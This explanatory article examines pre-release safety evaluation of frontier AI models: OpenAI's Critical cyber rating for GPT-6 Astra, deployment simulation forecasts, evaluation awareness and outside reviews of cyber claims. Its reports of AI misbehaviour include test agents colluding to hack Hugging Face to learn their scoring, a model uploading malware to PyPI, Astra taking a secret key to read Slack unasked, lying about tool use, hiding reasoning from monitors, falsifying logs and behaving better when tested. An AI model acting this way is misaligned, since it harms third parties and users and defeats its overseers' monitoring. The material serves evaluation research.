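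The release date would have been harder to predict from the framework. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. That version did not specify them, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who took the halt clause literally might have expected a long delay, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the warning.

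In its next post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, that its largest planned run was still on hold, and that it planned to revise the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI's own post that day said only that the model "may meet" the threshold.

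The halt clause applies to a model that has reached the threshold, so while OpenAI was still deciding whether Astra had, it could continue smaller-scale work under stricter controls without clearly breaking its rule. On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical and said in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly described Astra as both Critical and inadequately protected. This shows that a developer can satisfy a strict rule partly through the timing of its verdict. It is not evidence of bad faith, since the company did stop some training and the tests took time.

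The 18 August post about the largest run was more useful for predicting when Astra's successors would arrive than when Astra would, though it was easy to misread as a sign that Astra would be late. On 1 September OpenAI explained that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, and that it had restarted the paused large run on 28 August.

### The evidence for "Critical"

The 1 September post contained the first detailed results. To call Astra Critical, OpenAI had to show that the model could break into many well-defended systems without human help, or devise new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

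Astra's 100% score on attacks that use known software flaws came from a benchmark called ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model may have seen descriptions of these flaws during training (contamination), so it built a newer internal test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

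The post also included evidence about safeguards. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore failed on 8.5% of the prompts, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%.

OpenAI wrote that it would release Astra soon and restrict its advanced cybersecurity functions. It also noted that its capability results applied to Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, so customers could predict that the ordinary product would be much less useful for this work than the scores suggested. The system card confirmed this two days later with results from test requests for a demonstration attack, which defenders use to prove a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

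### What only the system card revealed

OpenAI released the model on 3 September with a short safety overview and the full card. The card shows how much the headline figures depended on the way OpenAI measured them. Astra got its perfect ExploitBench score with five attempts at each of 41 flaws, and one full success on a flaw earned full marks for it. OpenAI also acknowledged that the score might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it was given, then succeeded by using a different known flaw that it recalled. The newer test is therefore better evidence of what Astra can do with unfamiliar software.

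The gap between the models' refusal rates may also be smaller on other prompts. OpenAI used AI attackers to write the test prompts and instructed them to defeat its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly, and its 59% does not describe how it handles ordinary requests. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. The test also left out the filters that customers' requests pass through, so the product should block more than 91.5%.

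The Critical rating relied heavily on tests by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. It took less than 12 hours on the operating system and 29 hours on the browser. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version.

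Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The framework requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two in its expert tests. A stricter reader could have called the result "cannot rule out". OpenAI's reading was more cautious because it committed the company to stronger safeguards.

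Only the card gave the ratings for the other two areas. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, because it exceeded the warning scores on three of four tests when refusals were counted as correct answers. OpenAI rated Astra below High in self-improvement, where High is defined as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Three days later, the company announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. The two claims are compatible, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but someone who read only the later announcement could easily have overestimated the system.

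The card also describes how well the safeguards withstood attack. One part of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The company's searches found new ways to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, and it then tried to block them. Four private firms also searched, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. This is good evidence that breaking the safeguards takes skill and effort, but OpenAI expects that some general methods of breaking them will always exist.

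OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient. They relied on an internal report, which the card only summarizes for the public. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence of what the model was doing, which is a reason for caution about the company's monitoring.

On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI updated the model's card to also caution that the absence of failures in its behaviour tests does not establish that the model will be reliable in other settings.

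### Gemini 4 and Claude Mythos 5.2

OpenAI opened Astra to the public but reserved its strongest hacking functions for vetted users. Google instead released Gemini 4 itself in stages, through its Fairwind Program. Only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among all models in late October 2026.

Limiting who can use a model gives some protection even against dangers that nobody has thought of, because fewer strangers can experiment with it. It also keeps out many harmless customers, who have to rely on other people's test results in the meantime. Limiting the model's functions instead lets most people benefit sooner, but filters then have to recognise dangerous requests, including those that attackers have disguised or split into innocent-looking parts. Under either approach, the word "released" is less useful to an outsider,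 and a customer needs to know which functions are available to which users.

Anthropic's release decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 depended on whether the model had crossed the higher of two thresholds in the company's policy on chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching that level. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold.

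The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a test would have to compare the model with a very small group of experts on work that no one can safely carry out in full. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its Critical level in biology. It based the warning scores for its three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and said the scores were difficult to set. Astra scored well below all of them, which is more reassuring than scoring just below, but a different group of experts might have led to different warning scores.

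The verdict may also affect the release date less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on detecting new threats, but its policy does not require it to halt development.

### Harm before release

Critics object that these procedures, which all lead up to a release, come too late. A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. A model used internally may also have access to valuable computers and code that customers can't reach.

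The clearest evidence for the objection comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. No customer had asked for the attack, and Astra was not involved.

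OpenAI's later testing suggested that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, its customers had better-protected models than its own testers did. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on the website of US congressman Ted Lieu, reports a similar problem with a Meta model, which hacked an outside system while still in development. The model had internet access because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly.

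Both incidents happened during tests. To measure hacking ability properly, testers have to weaken the model's refusals, give it hard targets and let it keep trying. A developer has to decide how securely to contain the model before it has the test results, so it must rely on a forecast. In July, OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the level that requires the strictest safeguards during development.

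OpenAI's two-week training pause gave it time to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Before the incident, it monitored only the internal work it considered riskiest. It now monitors every training run and test with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alarm is of the most serious kind and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also requires new versions of Astra to pass behaviour tests before its staff can use them widely, which in effect adds a check before the release decision.

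To find out whether Astra would behave better, OpenAI built a test based on the incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted easier targets nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack these targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result did not carry over to every similar situation, however. OpenAI's system card also reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose simulated exercises appeared to leave internet access open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. OpenAI also found some unauthorised actions when it replayed internal coding tasks.

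The decision to release a model is still important because release gives millions of strangers access, and some of them will deliberately look for ways to cause harm. Their access is weaker than that of the fairly small number of known people who use the model internally. A model could therefore be safe enough for internal use but not for release, or the reverse. A developer needs separate tests for the two decisions, and most announcements describe only the release tests.

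Some employees doubt that their companies' newest models can pass the later gate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, says staff have debated whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, others want the companies to stop training, and some fear that executives will put profit first. The sources told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

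More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but they are anonymous and may be unusually worried, so we can't tell what share of the staff agrees with them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic also said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

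Anthropic accepts the main point of the objection, and it also identifies a weakness in the proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Doing so would stop outsiders from misusing the models directly, but the models could still misbehave and thieves could still copy their weights. Outsiders would probably also learn less about the models, because developers normally publish a system card when they release one. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models it has already reported on. The company has made no such promise for an internal model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

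## Can behaviour after release be predicted before it?

Capability thresholds concern the worst that a model could do. Before release, developers also want to know how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, for example by inventing a fact or falsely claiming to have run a search. Safety test scores predict this poorly. OpenAI tests models on "challenging prompts", which are real user messages that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of those about non-violent crime, and the later GPT-5.4 to none. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of such answers in real ChatGPT conversations fell only slightly, from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

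### Why a test score is not a rate

Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, because a random sample of users' messages would mostly produce harmless replies. The scores therefore don't measure how a model behaves on the mix of messages that users send. A developer can try to convert scores into rates in real use by using the relationship between the two in earlier models. For non-violent crime, this method gave an estimate for GPT-5.4 of 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the real rate.

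Tests also cover only problems that someone has thought of. GPT-5.1 learned to use its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI was not yet tracking this behaviour when it released the model.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can distort the results of even a broad and representative test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it will behave worse with users than it did in testing.

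### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to avoid all three problems with a method they call deployment simulation. Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
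2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any new kind to its list, fixes a grading procedure for each category and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading procedures to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results with the forecast.

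For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 for 17% of a restaurant bill, GPT-5.4 gets the same request. If GPT-5.4 does the calculation in the browser and presents this as a search, the grader counts one case of calculator hacking.

In the paper's notation, *X* is the new model and *Y* is the model whose conversations it replays. For a category *c*, r_c(X → Y) is the predicted rate and r_c(X) is the realised rate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r_c(5.4 → 5.2).

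The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out business customers, developers and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates do not describe all use of these models. For each release, the team used GPT-5 as the grader and tracked 20 categories, such as hateful content, fabricated facts and false claims about tools.

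For the first three models, the team already had the outcomes when it ran the simulations. The test on GPT-5.4 was stricter. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved its software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore blind, but the team did not make them entirely before the release.

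### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the nine categories where it can be compared with the challenging prompts, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

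Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them are retrospective. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the scores predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is smaller, with 9 correct predictions out of 10 against 7 for the prompts.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, including the best and the worst. The first column is also what someone would forecast by assuming that nothing will change.

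| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe answers on self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change at predicting rates (p = 0.66, when a value below 0.05 would have counted as support). It succeeded with directions because the team predicted them by comparing a simulated GPT-5.2 with a simulated GPT-5.4, so an error that affected both simulations cancelled out. To predict a rate, the team used only the simulated GPT-5.4, and the error remained. On self-harm, the simulated rate fell from 6.2 to 5.5, which correctly indicated a fall.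 But the real rate fell from 5.1 to 3.7, so the old rate was closer to the new one than the forecast of 5.5 was.

The assumption of no change is also hard to beat when little changes. The simulation was closer than this assumption in only three of the nine categories that changed less than 1.5-fold, but in eight of the eleven that changed more.

The formal comparison also gave most weight to common behaviours. If *K* of *N* real replies show a behaviour, a forecast *p* receives the penalty

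−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

By this measure, the 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts added more to the simulation's error than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The simulation would have come out ahead on average if fabricated facts alone were left out, and much further behind if lies about tools were. A result that depends so heavily on single categories doesn't settle which method forecasts rates better. But a safety team that assumes no change can never anticipate an increase. Lies about tools tripled with GPT-5.4, and only the simulation gave any sign of that increase.

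The evidence that simulated rates beat rates estimated from challenging prompts is also tentative. The March forecasts gave p = 0.13 and the April forecasts gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had put the challenging prompts at a disadvantage, which left p at 0.047. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

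The fifth step cannot reveal a mistake in the grading, because the forecast and the outcome both depend on the same grader. If the grader overlooked half of all fabricated facts, the predicted and observed rates would both be half what they should be, and the forecast would look just as accurate.

### A 21-fold miss

OpenAI's simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2.

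An error like this can arise because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulated environment differed from the real product. To separate the two, the team ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)].

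The first ratio on the right compares the real product with the simulation on conversations from the same release, so it measures the error due to the environment. The second compares new conversations with old ones in the same simulated environment. Changing the conversations never caused more than about a 2.5-fold error in any category, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8.

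Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate the replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. If they are right, the largest errors are an engineering problem, which is easier to solve than predicting what people will ask. A developer can look for such errors before a release by having the old model replay its own conversations, although this would miss errors that affect only the new model.

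### Models that recognise a test

To measure evaluation awareness, the team showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

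A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test of its honesty or obedience. These remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in such tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

A model can start remarking on safety tests without any training on such tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a stage of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable. During that stage, the share of safety-test runs in which the model remarked on the test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

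Later training may remove a model's remarks about being graded or monitored without removing its awareness. In one test, a model could falsify a log to hide readings above a permitted limit. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, its misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and its reasoning about grading or monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether o3 now behaved well for the right reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

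### Simulating the tools

An agent's next action depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the agent's tools, because connecting an untested model to live systems could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict. When the agent tries to open a file, the second model generates what the file system would have returned.

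Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the tool simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge, also a language model, then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these four aids, and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

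A judge can overlook a difference that would change how an agent behaves, so parity does not prove that a forecast is accurate. A test in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions provides more direct evidence. The rates of misbehaviour in the replays were roughly within the margin of error of the real rates.

Simulation can also help developers who do not need accurate rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and the method has caught failed tool calls and a wrongly configured server. The bank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

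### GPT-6 Astra and 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra before its release. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one with simulated tools. A monitoring model graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

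Astra received 34 level 3 flags (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither model received a level 4 flag. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Flags at levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and without asking for permission, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

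Astra improved less in the simulation than in the test that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It never attacked a forbidden target in that test, but OpenAI's staff give agents a far wider range of work than the test covers. The halving in the simulation is therefore probably the better guide to how much safer Astra is in everyday coding.

Evaluation awareness complicates even this result. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. However, that check misses any awareness the model doesn't write down. The monitor also relied on the written reasoning to judge misbehaviour, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that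 reasoning, which could by itself lower the number of flags. The simulated tools were also less convincing than in the earlier study, with a judge taking them for real 42.6% of the time.

Awareness of being tested was far more common in purpose-built tests. The safety laboratory Apollo Research tried Astra in six scenarios in which it could deceive or sabotage, and the model voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

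OpenAI presented the coding simulation as evidence about use inside the company, because customers bring different work. It published only the simulated rates, and the September revisions to the card did not add the actual ones, so outsiders cannot yet carry out the fifth step for Astra.

### New uses and rare failures

Old conversations show what people asked of an old model, so they won't include the day-long jobs people will give a new model that can work unsupervised for that long. The models in the GPT-5 series were similar enough for this to matter little, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. They suggest using the most recent conversations, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models.

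The simulation also stops after a single reply, so it doesn't capture the bolder request a user may make after getting a bolder answer than before. In early experiments with chat, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Rare failures are a problem of arithmetic. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of one million is

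1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of it appearing at least once, and the audit would still have to detect it. The same failure would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method, at its present scale, to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe harms.

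Researchers are developing ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. Anthropic has published a method that estimates how likely individual prompts are to produce a harmful reply, then extrapolates to the much larger number of prompts a released model will receive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws replies from a source that produces harmful ones more often and then corrects for the difference. If that source makes a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Importance sampling can reveal a rare reply to a known prompt, but it doesn't help with prompts nobody has thought to include.

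### A failure that Anthropic's tests missed

Serious misbehaviour can depend on a situation that is missing from both the tests and the old conversations. Anthropic's assessment of four cybersecurity incidents (2026) describes hacking exercises that an outside partner had set up wrongly. The instructions said the Claude models had no internet access, but they did. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

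Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved by permitted means. When it later built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Their rates may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do on a real network.

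Anthropic also replayed the original incidents with other models, much as deployment simulation does, and the results are a reason for caution about the method. Claude Opus 5 always declined to continue when given the record of Mythos 5's attack just before a harmful step, but almost never declined when given the record of another model's attack. Anthropic warns that a single reply to another model's transcript does not reliably predict what a model would do on its own, because the new model starts from a situation that it might never have created. This matters more for an agent hundreds of steps into a job than in chat, where the user's last message largely determines the task.

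### Forecasts from public conversations

The published checks of the method's accuracy appear to come only from OpenAI, which holds both the private conversations and the rates observed after release. To test whether outsiders could use the method, OpenAI's researchers replaced the private conversations with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Contributors had shared these chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

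Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Both methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll could not tell whether this was because everyday chats reveal something general about a model's safety or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's models.

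WildChat is much less useful for predicting how agents will behave. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and few resemble long tasks that use tools. In the six categories most closely tied to such tasks, including calculator hacking and lies about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

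## Can outsiders check claims about a model they cannot freely use?

Researchers who forecast a model's behaviour from public conversations must still be able to run it. Few could run Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Anthropic wrote that AI models had shown "a striking ability to spot vulnerabilities and work out ways to exploit them" over the past year, and that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". Some critics suspected that these claims were marketing. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests, and that no disaster had followed the launch of GPT-5.5.

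Anthropic claimed a large improvement in two skills, finding software flaws and exploiting them. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for both and reached a different conclusion about each.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A program might reserve memory for a name of up to 100 characters but never check the length. A longer name would then overwrite neighbouring memory, a flaw known as a buffer overflow. Someone looking for the flaw has to notice the missing check, perhaps among millions of lines of code. An attacker also has to work out an input that overwrites the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run the attacker's commands.

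An attacker must be able to find a flaw and write a working exploit for it. A defender can repair the program as soon as someone finds the flaw, but a working exploit helps by proving that the flaw is real and serious.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Most public cybersecurity tests measure exploitation. Epoch AI collected about fifteen and combined them in one index, since few models have taken all of them. The usual method for such an index gives each model an ability *A* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

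expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))),

where *s* determines how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Software then looks for the values that best fit all the published scores.

The formula also shows why an easy test can hide a large difference between models. If *s* is 1 and two models score 98% and 99% on an easy test, they would score about 47% and 64% on a test 4 units harder. A few faulty questions could easily reverse the one-point gap, but not the 17-point gap.

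Epoch AI drew a straight line through the results since early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached the same level of exploitation ability in about November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is quite uncertain, but even the low end of its interval is ahead of the trend.

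Epoch AI had to correct some of the scores. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of these flaws allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum, so a model that exploited 400 flaws would score 69% instead of 45%. Epoch AI reports that any maximum above 50% gives similar results.

The index also isn't fully independent of Anthropic. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from big improvements on four tests. Anthropic created and ran one of them, a set of 405 digital contracts that attackers had exploited. Outsiders created the other three, including the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

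### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI places an agent on a simulated network of several computers and gives it an objective. The agent has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself, often through a long chain of steps. On a network called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If Mythos Preview and one rival were equally able and succeeded three times in 20 combined attempts, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. Every other model failed, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The result also agrees with AISI's separate tests of single tasks, where Mythos Preview solved even the longest ones.

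Epoch AI could not include Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower in its index because the index uses the average number of steps a model completes, and AISI had published only the number of complete attacks. Even a careful outside analysis depends on which figures the people with access choose to publish.

### Two versions called Mythos Preview

The index includes two versions of Mythos Preview. One is an early internal Anthropic checkpoint that scored about the same as GPT-5.5, and the other is the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Some organisations had tested only the early one, as in Microsoft's test of whether models can turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them.

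Commentators who concluded from such results that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on accurate results from the wrong model. They also had some reason to think that the partners' version was no better, because several tests in the early comparisons were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The gap became clear only after AISI tested the April version and researchers released harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

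Mixing up checkpoints can also make a newer model's improvement look larger than it is. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than "an early checkpoint" of Mythos Preview. A reader who overlooks those words might credit Mythos 5 with gains already present in the April version. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. Most of these mistakes would disappear if developers gave every checkpoint a version number and evaluators printed it beside each score.

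### More flaws found, and more money spent

Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It therefore counted the flaws rated High or Critical that 21 well-known organisations reported each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The timing fits Anthropic's claim, but the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are:

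flaws found = searching effort × flaws found per unit of effort.

By May the number of flaws found had grown 3.62-fold. If the organisations searched three times as much as before, they found only about 1.2 times as many flaws per unit of effort. If they searched five times as much, they found fewer per unit than before. Nobody has published the increase in effort, but it was probably large. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits. At the price Anthropic set for partners who use up their credits, that would pay for about 1.3 million jobs, each with two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens. OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the spending.

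Dividing the number of flaws found by effort can also understate a model's progress. Searches find the easiest flaws first, so each extra dollar spent on the same code usually yields less. A better model could have a lower yield per dollar than its predecessor simply because people used it much more. The May count could still rise, because flaws often become public some time after they are discovered.

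A controlled comparison would be more informative. Anthropic's partners could give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code, instructions and budget, then have engineers check the reports without knowing which model wrote them. In Epoch AI's summary of their accounts, the partners mostly made other comparisons. Mozilla compared the model with elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, did say that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but the summary gives no figure.

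There is also evidence that older or smaller models could already find many of these flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that some small models with downloadable weights can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This seriously challenges the claim that Mythos Preview is a leap forward in finding flaws. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program, so the strength of AISLE's result depends on how much code the small models had to search.

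### What curl's experience can prove

The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had.

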